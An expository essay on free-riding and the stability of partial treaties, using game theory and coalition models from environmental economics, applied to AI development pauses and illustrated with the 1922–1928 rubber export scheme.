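# Free-riding and the stability of partial treaties: how a race with non-signatories weakens cooperation among signatories

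## The problem: a treaty that some states do not join

A partial treaty binds some of the states whose conduct affects a problem (the signatories) and leaves the others (the outsiders) free. Lawyers prefer to call the bound states "parties", because a state can sign a treaty before it accepts the obligation, but "signatories" is the everyday word. Signatories accept some burdensome form of restraint, such as burning less coal, building fewer warships or slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and political scientists have long studied when outsiders weaken the signatories' willingness to maintain this restraint, mostly in the context of environmental and arms treaties.

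In a simple example, only three states, A, B and C, can build very powerful AI. A and B are level, and C is about a year behind. A and B fear that the next generation of systems could escape human control, so they agree to stop training them. C declines to join the agreement and continues developing its own systems.

C now enjoys whatever safety the pause brings without giving anything up. Fewer projects are running, so an accident, which would have hurt C too, is less likely. Benefiting from others' restraint without sharing in it is called free-riding. But C also catches up with A and B after a year, and after two it may have systems that they lack, with all their commercial and military uses. This is rivalry, the part of a state's payoff that depends on its position relative to others. The two problems affect A and B differently, though people often confuse them because the same state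 causes both. With free-riding alone, A and B still benefit from their own restraint, only less than if C had helped. Rivalry can turn that benefit into a loss.

### Nobody to compel them

C has broken no law. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The Convention's term for such a state is a "third State".

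A and B have consented to the treaty, but it is hard to say what holds them to it. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no institution can make and enforce international law, so a policy that benefits a state if others cooperate may end in disaster if they do not. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but as the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out in a chapter on environmental treaties, nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or to bear the punishment. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but hardly against its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, because each has a veto.

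Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls participation in a treaty voluntary both because a state need not join and because nobody can reliably make it comply once it has joined. A treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that keeping to the terms is in each signatory's own interest, given how the others will respond. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already treated the lack of an enforcer as the essential feature of such agreements.

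A self-enforcing treaty can include punishments, such as a ban on trade with outsiders, but the signatories have to carry them out themselves, and doing so usually hurts them too. Barrett concludes from this that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the most benefit, because deterring free-riders then takes penalties so severe that nobody believes they would be imposed.

### What restraint is worth to each state

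The benefit of restraint is often a public good, which means that nobody can exclude a state from it and one state's benefit leaves no less for the others. A stable climate is the usual example. Suppose that each of three states, A, B and C, loses 3 a year if it practises restraint, and that its restraint brings every state, itself included, a benefit of 2. If all three practise restraint, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. If none does, each gets 0. If only A and B do, they each get 4 − 3 = 1, and C gets 4.

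A state's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. Here a state loses 3 by restraining itself and gets back only 2 of the benefit, so its best response is always to race, or advance as fast as it can. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every state is making its best response, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, the only Nash equilibrium is for all three states to race, and each gets 0.

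The treaty between A and B avoids this by making each one's restraint depend on the other's. If B quits while A carries on, B gets 2 and A gets −1. A would then quit too, and both would fall to 0. If B foresees this, it stays, because staying gives it 1 and quitting would leave it with 0. B may resent C's payoff of 4, but that payoff doesn't change what B gains by staying.

### Three small games

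When only two states matter, a table can show the reasoning. Each state either restrains itself or races, which makes four outcomes, and the prediction depends on how each state ranks them. Analysts can easily overlook one of the four. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building, but did not consider the possibility that neither would build.

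In the example above, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma while C races. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The game therefore predicts that both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. An outside enforcer could fix this by fining each racer 2, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. The FAO chapter works through a similar penalty. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates the game with nuclear weapons. A state loses 1 by building them, and takes 2 from its rival if it builds alone. If both build, each loses 1 and takes nothing. Building therefore leaves a state better off by 1 whether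 or not its rival builds.

Now swap the two best outcomes, so that a state would rather share restraint than race ahead alone. This is the trust game.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who will all eat well if each keeps his place around the stag, but any of whom may chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. Each side's best response is to do what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. Which one comes about depends on what each side believes about the other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. The greater the advantage of mutual restraint over racing alone, the less confidence A needs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a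 race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks) is such a game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

In chicken, the order of the prisoner's dilemma changes at the bottom instead, and a mutual race becomes the worst outcome of all.

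| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each player's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, so the predicted outcome is that one state races and the other gives way. Both states want to be the one that races, which gives each a reason to commit early and visibly. If both commit, both race, and each ends up worse off than if it had given way.

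Suppose one of the two players is an outsider that will race whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a signatory facing it would race too, but it would have raced against any partner, so the outsider doesn't affect its choice. In the trust game, the outsider leads the signatory to race when it would have held back alongside a partner it could rely on. In chicken, the outsider's racing gives the signatory a reason to keep holding back. The claim that outsiders erode a signatory's willingness to hold back therefore fits the trust game best, and people who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma while blaming the outsider are mixing two arguments. Which game AI resembles is disputed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that it can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game much like the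 trust game, depending on whether the expected gain from racing for first place outweighs the shared harm of a catastrophe.

The tables describe a single encounter between two states, but states that meet repeatedly can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to retaliate, if they care enough about the future. Barrett warns that this may fail with three or more states once they can renegotiate. After a breach, the remaining signatories may prefer to repair the treaty rather than carry out a punishment that hurts them, and a state tempted to cheat can foresee this.

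### Staying out, cheating and leaving

Non-participation means never joining a treaty. India, for example, has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it does not violate the treaty by having nuclear weapons. Non-compliance means remaining a signatory but breaking the rules. Russia once threatened to do this under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The other signatories indicated that they would restrict trade with Russia, and according to Barrett the trade threat worked. Withdrawal means leaving lawfully, usually after giving notice. Article 10 of the NPT permits a state to withdraw when it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

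A state can be close to both cheating and leaving, as Iran is now. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under the NPT, referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its safeguards obligations. Lawmakers then submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, a Hezbollah-affiliated outlet. In November Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on the parliamentary debate. The lawmakers point to American and Israeli attacks on Iran more than to a rival's build-up, and one of them, in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, complained that the treaty had "brought us no benefit".

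The legal difference matters in practice, Barrett explains, because a state has to comply only while it is a signatory. If it can leave without consequence, rules against cheating achieve little. The largest breach to worry about is a signatory behaving exactly as it would outside the treaty. If the others can credibly punish that, they can credibly punish anything smaller, so deterring departure is enough to deter cheating too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, therefore insists that a new climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance.

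A good record of compliance is weak evidence that a treaty has changed what states do, because they may sign only what they would have done anyway. Full membership can also hide free-riding if the treaty attracts every state by asking for very little. Some states outside a treaty are not free-riders, because they have no interest in the benefit it provides.

### How an outsider might unravel the treaty

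People debating AI usually make the argument in a single sentence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, for the view that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, documents with quotations that most advocates of a pause do not want one country to stop alone. They want a treaty that includes China, but other states could stay outside that treaty. The full argument has six premises, each open to challenge.

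1. Restraint is costly to the state that practises it, and its benefit is shared. Roussel and colleagues dispute the cost in the case of superintelligence, because a state that sufficiently fears losing control of it does better to pause whatever its rival does.
2. An outsider does not restrain itself. This is too strong, since an outsider benefits from its own restraint as well: in an FAO example with ten identical countries and a shared pollutant, each outsider still cuts 40 units, a tenth of what it would cut under full cooperation.
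3. The outsider's advance harms the signatories' relative position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the usual assumption that whoever wins the AI race gains a decisive advantage.
4. The harm grows with the depth or length of the signatories' restraint. How fast it grows is disputable, since an outsider that starts far behind may advance for years before it threatens anyone.
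5. At some point the harm exceeds what the treaty gives a signatory, which then leaves or stops complying. Jervis gives a reason to doubt that this point always arrives: a state that can survive being exploited can afford to wait, as opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed the United States could.
6. Each departure strengthens the case for the next. In the FAO example, which contains no rivalry, the opposite happens: a country gains 12,600 by leaving a treaty of all ten, 600 by leaving a treaty of four and nothing by leaving a treaty of three.

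The invented numbers for A, B and C show how rivalry can undermine the treaty. Without rivalry, the treaty is worth 1 a year to each of A and B, and it can last indefinitely however much C gains from it. Now suppose that holding back also makes each signatory lose position, a loss of 0.4 in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third, which it could avoid by racing. The treaty is then worth 0.6 to each signatory in the first year, 0.2 in the second and −0.2 in the third. In the third year A does better to resume racing, even though B has kept every promise. If A can see in the first year that B will be in the same position in the third, A may resume sooner.

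## Free-riding and how many states a treaty can hold

In the example of A, B and C, rivalry broke the treaty in its third year. Without rivalry the treaty could last, but C still had no reason to join. Since the early 1990s economists have studied how many states a treaty can hold in this milder situation, where outsiders free-ride but threaten nobody. Most of this work is about pollution. In the best-known version of their model, a treaty can hold three states, whether the problem is shared by ten states or two hundred.

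### Two conditions borrowed from cartels

The model began as a theory about companies. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, considered an industry in which some firms form a cartel and cut output to raise the price. The other firms sell at the same high price without cutting their output, so they earn more than the members. George Stigler had described the difficulty in 1950, writing that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". It seemed to follow that a cartel would collapse as its members left to earn more outside it.

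d'Aspremont and colleagues found a gap in this argument. A member that is thinking of leaving should not look at what outsiders earn now. It should look at what it would earn as an outsider once it had left, when the cartel would be one firm smaller and the price lower. This comparison gives two conditions. For a treaty, let S(k) be what a signatory gets when k states have signed, and O(k) what an outsider gets.

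- Internal stability means that no signatory would do better by leaving: S(k) ≥ O(k − 1).
- External stability means that no outsider would do better by joining: O(k) ≥ S(k + 1).

A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that at least one stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. Their proof starts with a cartel of one firm and adds firms for as long as the next one gains by joining. This process ends when no further firm wants to join or every firm is inside, and at that size no member gains by leaving. If the industry consists of infinitely many tiny firms, though, no cartel is stable, because a member stays only if leaving would hurt it, and one departure doesn't change the price. In the one example they worked out fully, the only stable cartel in an industry of four or more firms has three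 members.

In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) applied the idea to pollution treaties. They also required a treaty to be profitable, meaning that its signatories do better than they would with no treaty. They found that some treaties pass both tests, but that these tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating states. Barrett (1994) concluded that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little when many states share a resource.

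*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) describes the standard form of the model, which has two stages. First, all states decide, simultaneously and only once, whether to join a single treaty open to all. Then the signatories choose the restraint that maximizes their total payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The model assumes that signatories comply.

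### Where the number three comes from

Suppose that N identical states share a problem. Each unit of restraint is worth b to every state, whoever practises it. A state that practises q units pays (c/2)q², so each further unit costs it more than the last. If Q is the total restraint of all states, a state's payoff is

bQ − (c/2)q².

An outsider keeps adding restraint until the next unit costs it as much as it brings. A further unit brings it b and costs it cq, so it stops at q = b/c. The signatories count the benefit to all k of them. To them together a further unit is worth kb, and it still costs cq, so each signatory goes on to kb/c, which is k times what an outsider does. Total restraint is then (b/c)(k² + N − k), and the payoffs are

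S(k) = (b²/c)(N − k + k²/2)

O(k) = (b²/c)(N − k + k² − 1/2).

To see whether a signatory stays, compare what it would lose by leaving with what it would save. Measure restraint in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c. A signatory that leaves cuts its own restraint from k to 1 and so loses k − 1 in benefit. The other k − 1 signatories now have one beneficiary fewer to count, so each of them cuts its restraint by 1, which costs the leaver another k − 1. Its whole loss is 2(k − 1). Its saving is the cost of k units less the cost of one, which is (k² − 1)/2, or (k − 1)(k + 1)/2. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

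2(k − 1) ≥ (k − 1)(k + 1)/2.

Dividing both sides by k − 1 leaves 4 ≥ k + 1, so k can be at most 3. This limit doesn't depend on b or c, because both the loss and the saving are multiples of b²/c. It doesn't depend on N either, because every outsider does b/c whether the signatory stays or goes. The treaty stays small because the loss from leaving grows linearly with the number of signatories, while the saving grows roughly with the square of that number.

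A treaty with two members also meets both conditions, since a third state is indifferent between joining and staying out. The FAO chapter assumes that an indifferent state joins, and most economists give the stable size as three.

With ten states and b = c = 1 the payoffs look like this.

| Number of signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | A signatory that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
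| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

(The FAO's ten-country example is the same model with every payoff multiplied by 400.)

In a treaty of three, each signatory gets 11.5 and each outsider gets 15.5. A signatory that left would still get 11.5, because the two remaining signatories would then do less. A fourth signatory would get 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving, so a treaty of four does not last. Full cooperation would give every state 50, more than four times what each of the three signatories gets, but a single state could then raise its payoff to 81.5 by leaving.

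The ten states get a total of 95 without a treaty, 143 with a treaty of three and 500 with full cooperation. The stable treaty captures 48 of a possible gain of 405, or about 12%. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, give the formula for this share for N states, 12(N − 2)/(N(N − 1)²). The share is two thirds for four states, 3% for twenty and about a tenth of 1% for a hundred. If only three states share the problem, all of them sign and the treaty captures the whole gain.

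The punishment for leaving is credible in this model, as the FAO chapter explains, because nobody has to make a sacrifice to carry it out. The remaining signatories reduce their restraint because less restraint is now best for them. But the punishment is also mild, since when one state leaves a treaty of ten, each of the other nine only goes from ten units of restraint to nine.

The model doesn't determine which three states sign. Ten states can form 120 different three-state treaties, and each state would rather be one of the seven outside. Finus points out that having no treaty is also an equilibrium, because if only one state announces that it will join, nothing changes.

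The signatories could try paying other states to join. A fourth signatory would raise the payoff of each of the first three from 11.5 to 14, a total gain of 7.5. The newcomer would need only 1.5 in compensation, since it would get 14 inside the treaty and had 15.5 outside. If each of the three paid it 0.5, they would still have 13.5 each. But any of the three could then leave and get 15.5 if the others kept the treaty going. This is why Carraro and Siniscalco find that such payments enlarge a treaty only if the states can commit themselves in some way. With enough commitment, the payments can bring in every state.

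### Large treaties with little to gain

The number three is specific to this model. In the example of A, B and C, a state could only restrain itself fully or not at all, and the stable treaty had two signatories. In this all-or-nothing case, which Karp and Simon analyse, the stable number of signatories is r rounded up to a whole number, where r is the cost of restraint to a state divided by the benefit it brings to any one state. For A, B and C, r was 3/2. If fewer states sign, their restraint costs them more as a group than it brings them, and if more sign, one can leave knowing that the rest will still restrain themselves. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, also uses an all-or-nothing choice. He finds that on some problems three states can be too many to sustain full cooperation, while on others even 200 are few enough.

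So treaties can be large, but mainly where full cooperation would bring little gain. In an all-or-nothing example with 200 states, each state's restraint gives every state a benefit of 1. If a state gives up 2.5 to restrain itself, full cooperation would be worth 39,500 in total, but the stable treaty has only three signatories. If it gives up 179.5, the stable treaty has 180 signatories, but full cooperation would be worth only 4,100. The treaty achieves most of that gain, but nearly all of it goes to the 20 outsiders, who get 180 each, while each signatory gets 0.5.

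Barrett found the same relation between size and stakes in a model where further restraint brings less and less benefit. According to the FAO chapter, the stable treaty in this model can include anywhere from none to all of the states. When many states share the problem, the treaty includes many of them only if full cooperation would achieve little more than the states would separately. Later writers call this the paradox of cooperation. Full cooperation may add little because restraint is so burdensome that even a treaty of all states would require little of it, or so easy that each state would practise most of it anyway.

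Barrett's large treaties also depend on who moves first. The order of moves makes no difference in the derivation above, because an outsider's restraint is b/c whatever the signatories do. But if each additional unit of restraint brings less benefit than the last, outsiders restrain themselves more when signatories restrain themselves less, and signatories that choose first can exploit this. *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2022) separates two effects on these signatories. They restrain themselves more because they count the harm to one another, and less because they know outsiders will make up part of any shortfall. In a small treaty the second effect is larger, so signatories restrain themselves less than outsiders do and are better off. The first effect grows relative to the second as the treaty grows, and at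 one critical size the two cancel, so every state behaves as it would without a treaty.

Diamantoudi and colleagues derive a formula for this critical size:

(N(1 + a) + f)/(1 + a + f).

Here f is the rate at which the marginal benefit of emissions falls divided by the rate at which their marginal damage rises, and a is the rate at which that benefit falls divided by the rate at which the marginal cost of cleanup rises. With ten states and f = 10, the critical size is about 1.8 when a is near 0 (cleanup is prohibitively expensive), 5.7 when a is 10 and 9.2 when a is 100. Cheaper cleanup technology makes larger treaties stable. But the stable treaty is close to the critical size, at which signatories do what they would have done alone, so it achieves very little however many states join.

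Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) showed in *Stable International Environmental Agreements* that some of Barrett's large treaties are also impossible, because the cuts they require would push emissions below zero. They solved the model with signatories moving first and each state choosing its emissions. When they ruled out negative emissions and more than four states shared the problem, they found exactly one stable treaty. It had two, three or four signatories, whose welfare was close to the lowest that a treaty of any size would give them. In the 2022 model, where states choose emissions and clean-up separately, large stable treaties are possible without negative emissions, but they still achieve little.

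Real environmental treaties have many more than three members. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average is 25, and more than three quarters have over five. The climate treaties fit the theory fairly well. Almost every state signed the Framework Convention of 1992, which, as Finus notes, sets no specific cuts. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, 35 countries accepted targets that averaged 5% below their 1990 emissions. Still, the fit is weak evidence, because it is hard to establish what signatories would have done without a treaty, so someone who believes the theory can call any large treaty shallow.

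### What the others do when one state leaves

The model assumes that when a state leaves, the rest stay together and adjust. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reject this assumption. Their rival concept of stability, the gamma-core, assumes that if any state or group of states leaves, the whole coalition dissolves and each remaining state does what is best for itself alone. A treaty is in the gamma-core if no state or group could do better by leaving under those conditions.

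In the ten-state example this reverses the result. A state that stays in the treaty of ten gets 50. If it leaves, the other nine stop cooperating, and it gets 9.5, as it would without a treaty, instead of 81.5. Groups also lose by leaving. Nine states that left together would get 41.5 each, and smaller groups would get less. The treaty of all ten is therefore stable. If states differ, Chander and Tulkens add payments that cover each polluter's costs, funded by states in proportion to the damage that further pollution does them. Tulkens's *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (1997) had described the two camps as defending "small stable coalitions" and a "grand stable coalition".

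The outcome depends on whether the threat to dissolve the treaty is credible. After one state has left, the other nine can keep their treaty and get 41.5 each, or dissolve it and get 9.5 each. Barrett does not find the threat credible. Chander and Tulkens answer that it is rational for states that look ahead. They argue that letting an important state leave is so wasteful that the others do better to threaten to dissolve the treaty, which brings the state back before they have to carry out the threat. They accept that the others may reasonably let an unimportant state go.

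The example partly supports their answer, because the nine could not count on keeping 41.5. A second state could leave and get 65.5, then a third could leave, and if each looked only one step ahead, the treaty would shrink to three. But even the last three signatories would have 11.5, more than the 9.5 they would get by dissolving the treaty, so dissolving it would still hurt them. Finus objects that only full cooperation can be stable under so strong a punishment, so the theory cannot explain why states so often fail to cooperate.

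The prospect of further departures can hold a treaty together, although in the popular argument about outsiders it pulls the treaty apart. States need only look ahead; they don't have to threaten to dissolve the treaty. Suppose five of the ten states have signed and one considers leaving. It would get 21.5 at first instead of 17.5. But a treaty of four is unstable, so another state would leave, and the first would end up with 15.5. A state that foresees this stays. The same reasoning makes a treaty of eight stable, but not one of six, seven, nine or ten. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, in *International Environmental Agreements*, find more generally that treaties among states with such foresight can be much larger, although not always efficient.

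Harstad's model produces large treaties through a different kind of reaction to a state staying out. In it, states also invest in green technology, and the signatories choose how long their treaty will last. If the treaty can prescribe investment as well as emissions, few states join, as in the older models. If it can prescribe only emissions, participation can be much higher. If an expected signatory stays out, the others sign a short agreement and wait for it to return. Under a short agreement each state invests little, because a state with more green technology will have to accept deeper cuts at the next round of bargaining. This low investment also hurts the state that stayed out. The threat of a short agreement is credible because the others benefit from waiting, and under some conditions it can sustain full cooperation.

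### Costs that do not rise smoothly

Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, find that stable treaties are no larger when states differ in how much pollution harms them. Differences can even destabilize a treaty that would have been stable among identical states. The FAO chapter suggests that differences do make it easier to see how a treaty would form, because some states gain more from joining than others.

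The shape of the cost of restraint matters more. Karp and Simon split a state's gain from joining into two steps. The joiner first raises its restraint to the level of the existing signatories, which leaves it worse off. Then all the signatories raise their restraint together, because they now count one more beneficiary, and the joiner gains from that. In the ten-state example, the k-th signatory loses (k − 2)²/2 in the first step and gains 1/2 in the second. The third state therefore breaks even, while the fourth loses 2 and gains 0.5.

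Karp and Simon prove that, if each unit of restraint brings the same benefit, a stable treaty has at most three members when the cost of a further unit rises in a straight line, and at most two when it rises ever more steeply. The pessimistic result therefore extends beyond the quadratic cost in the example. But if the cost of a further unit rises steeply at first and then levels off, one more signatory can set off a large joint increase in restraint. Karp and Simon show that a treaty of any size can then be stable and can, in principle, capture all the possible gains.

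The larger the treaty, the more the cost of a further unit of restraint must level off. In the ten-state example, a fourth signatory will stay if this cost rises only a quarter as fast beyond the three units that the others already practise as it did before. For all ten to stay, it must rise only one sixty-fourth as fast beyond nine units, and the tenth signature would then move every state from nine units of restraint to 73. A large treaty is therefore possible, but not necessarily likely.

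Karp and Simon give an example about electricity. Suppose that a country which burns coal can cut half its emissions by switching to gas, at a cost of 0.6, or all of them by switching to solar power, at a cost of 2.9. A full cut by one country is worth 1 to every country. Four signatories do best by switching to gas, and five do best by switching to solar. If one of the five leaves, the other four go back to gas, and the country that left gets 2.0 instead of the 2.1 it would get by staying. Because each signatory knows this, the treaty of five holds.

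The treaty of five is only just stable. If solar costs 3.05, staying is worth 1.95 and the treaty fails. At 3.2, a treaty of six is stable. Karp and Simon stress this sensitivity to costs. Their result refutes the claim that self-enforcing treaties must be small, but there is no reason to expect a large one without knowing the costs in some detail. They also note that laboratory experiments on the simplest version of the game moderately support the prediction that few will join.

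Economists still start from the pessimistic result that self-interested countries fail to form large and effective coalitions. Diamantoudi, Hnatyshyn and Sartzetakis (2025) do so in *Shaping Climate Cooperation*, then add a reward for showing commitment, in the form of support from voters at home and a better reputation abroad.

### Outsiders who threaten nobody

In all these models, a signatory leaves only to avoid the burden of restraint, never because it fears falling behind. An outsider affects signatories' payoffs only through the restraint it still practises, which can only help them. Adding an eleventh state to the ten-state example, outside the treaty of three, raises each signatory's payoff from 11.5 to 12.5. But A and B would be unlikely to welcome a second outsider like C, building its own advanced AI while they hold back.

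## Outsiders who do more when signatories do less

The eleventh state in that example does no harm, because it practises the same restraint whatever the signatories do. Real outsiders often react. If a treaty lowers the world price of coal, they may burn more of it and undo part of what the signatories achieved. Economists call the share undone leakage. If outsiders give up L units of restraint for each unit the signatories add, total restraint rises by only 1 − L, but the signatories still bear the burden of the whole unit. L is the slope of the outsiders' best response, with the minus sign dropped.

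In the first example of a public good, A and B each gave up 3 a year and received 4, so their treaty was worth 1 to each. Suppose the treaty limits pollution, and C reacts by polluting more than it would have without the treaty. If this cancels a tenth of what A and B achieve, each receives 3.6 and the treaty is worth 0.6. If it cancels a quarter, each receives 3 and the treaty is worth nothing. Above a quarter, A and B would do better to abandon the treaty, even if they don't care about C's position relative to theirs.

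Nothing leaks in the ten-state example, but outsiders do react when each unit of restraint brings less benefit than the last. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, study this case. With m outsiders, leakage in the simplest version is

L = m/(m + r),

where r is the rate at which the cost of a further unit rises, divided by the rate at which its benefit falls. If r is 24, eight outsiders cancel 25% of what two signatories do, while a single outsider cancels only 4% of what nine do.

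Leakage also gives a signatory less to lose by leaving, because other states make up part of the restraint it gives up. The third signatory in the earlier model was only just willing to stay, so any leakage makes it leave. If all states choose their restraint at the same time, a treaty with leakage can hold at most two states. With ten states, even a two-state treaty breaks down once the eight outsiders would cancel more than about 26% of the signatories' restraint.

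Restraint is a strategic substitute if more of it by one state leads others to practise less, and a strategic complement if it leads them to practise more. Leakage is negative when restraint is a complement. In the three small games, restraint is a substitute in chicken, a complement in the trust game, and neither in the prisoner's dilemma, where the slope is zero.

### Coal, steel and engineers

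The fall in the price of coal is one channel of leakage, and it works even if the outsider's government has never thought about the treaty. Another is the movement of production. If a treaty makes steel more expensive to produce in signatory countries, buyers will get more of it elsewhere. If the foreign mills are dirtier, total emissions from steel could rise.

A pause in developing a technology could leak in similar ways. Engineers might move to C after A and B halt their projects, and investors might follow. Customers who want the most capable system would buy C's, and those sales would fund C's next system. C could also buy the computer chips that companies in A and B no longer wanted, probably for less. Engineers take their knowledge with them, so this kind of leakage may be harder to reverse than a fall in the price of coal.

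Only carbon leakage has a large body of estimates. Older simulations of climate policy in one group of countries typically put it at 5% to 25%. These results are hard to interpret because the simulations are so complex, so *A Model of the Model*, by Karney, Fullerton and Baylis (2025), uses simpler models to identify seven economic factors that determine leakage. A recent review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, finds that simulations generally predict some leakage, but that their estimates vary widely. The estimates are lower when the trading systems cover more of the world's emissions, as the formula above suggests. Studies of what happened after such systems began have found leakage through electricity trade between American states, and through investment that moved away from the European system and from China's pilot schemes.

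An OECD working paper on manufacturing trade, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimates leakage separately for many pairs of countries and industries. The median is about 3%, but the mean is 14% because some pairs have far more leakage than the rest, especially in small open economies and in basic metals. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) simulates a carbon tax across the whole Danish economy and finds leakage of about 70%, which it attributes to EU climate policies. Under the EU's cap on emissions, for example, firms elsewhere can use permits that Danish firms no longer need.

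At 14% leakage, each tonne by which world emissions fall costs the signatories 16% more than it would without leakage. At 70%, it costs more than three times as much. Signatories to a broad climate treaty could accept the first increase, but a country acting alone might not accept the second. These figures are a poor guide to how governments would react to a treaty, though, because, as Finus and colleagues point out, the simulations typically change policy in one place and hold other governments' policies fixed.

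### The rubber scheme of 1922–1928

In the rubber trade, outsiders replaced much of what other producers held back. In 1922 the world produced about 400,000 tons a year but used only about 300,000, and most British growers in Asia were close to ruin. A committee under Lord Stevenson considered restricting exports from Malaya and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), both under British rule. It first concluded that this could not succeed unless the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) took part. Leo Amery, colonial secretary when the scheme ended, recalled the reasoning in Parliament: "The leak in the vessel would be too large" (Hansard, 1928).

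The Dutch refused, the slump continued, and late in 1922 Britain went ahead without them. Each estate could export a set percentage of its standard output and faced a prohibitive duty on anything above that. The percentage rose or fell with the London price, which the scheme aimed to hold at one shilling and threepence a pound. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, British-owned estates produced 25% to 30% of the rubber in the Dutch East Indies, and they agreed to observe the limits voluntarily. With them, the scheme covered about 75% of world exports.

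In the first year the price averaged just under the target. Dutch growers received the same price and could sell all they could produce. Hansard's *Rubber exports* shows how quickly the shares shifted.

| Year | Exports from British Malaya (tons) | Exports from the Dutch East Indies (tons) | British territories' share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 151,000 | 71,000 | 69% |
| 1922 | 215,000 | 95,000 | 74% |
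| 1923 | 195,000 | 123,000 | 62% |
| 1924 | 180,000 | 152,000 | 59% |

Between 1922 and 1924 Malaya's rubber exports fell by 35,000 tons and those of the Dutch East Indies rose by 57,000. The implied leakage of more than 100% is an overestimate. A rubber tree takes six or seven years to become productive, so the extra Dutch rubber came from trees that growers had planted before the scheme began, and some of it would have reached the market anyway.

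In 1925 American demand briefly ran far ahead of supply, partly because a new low-pressure tyre needed about two pounds more rubber than the old one, and the price reached 4s. 8d. The government allowed full exports for most of 1926 and raised the target price to 1s. 9d. Then the price fell, and restriction no longer held it up. In 1927, according to Hansard's *Rubber output restriction*, Amery admitted that the scheme "must obviously benefit all producers who are not subject to restriction", but he saw no reason to expect lasting harm to British interests.

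A year later, Amery told Parliament that from 1922 to 1927 output had grown by 145% in the Dutch East Indies and by 13% in Malaya, and that the Dutch share of world exports had risen from 23% to 38%. Output from local growers in the Dutch colony, as distinct from the European estates, had risen from 17,000 tons to 100,000. Amery said about half of production was still under British control. Another member, Frank Nelson, who had worked in the region, put the British share of world output at 63%.

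Amery also explained why a shrinking share is damaging. If outsiders don't react, a group that controls 75% of world output must cut its own by about 27% (he said 30%) to reduce the total by 20%. A group that controls half must cut its own by 40%, or by 53% if outsiders replace a quarter of what it withholds. Deeper cuts also raise costs. The head of the Dunlop tyre company estimated that restriction had raised British estates' overheads from 3d. to 6d. a pound of rubber, and Amery added that only the Dutch had much reason to try better seed or new grafting methods.

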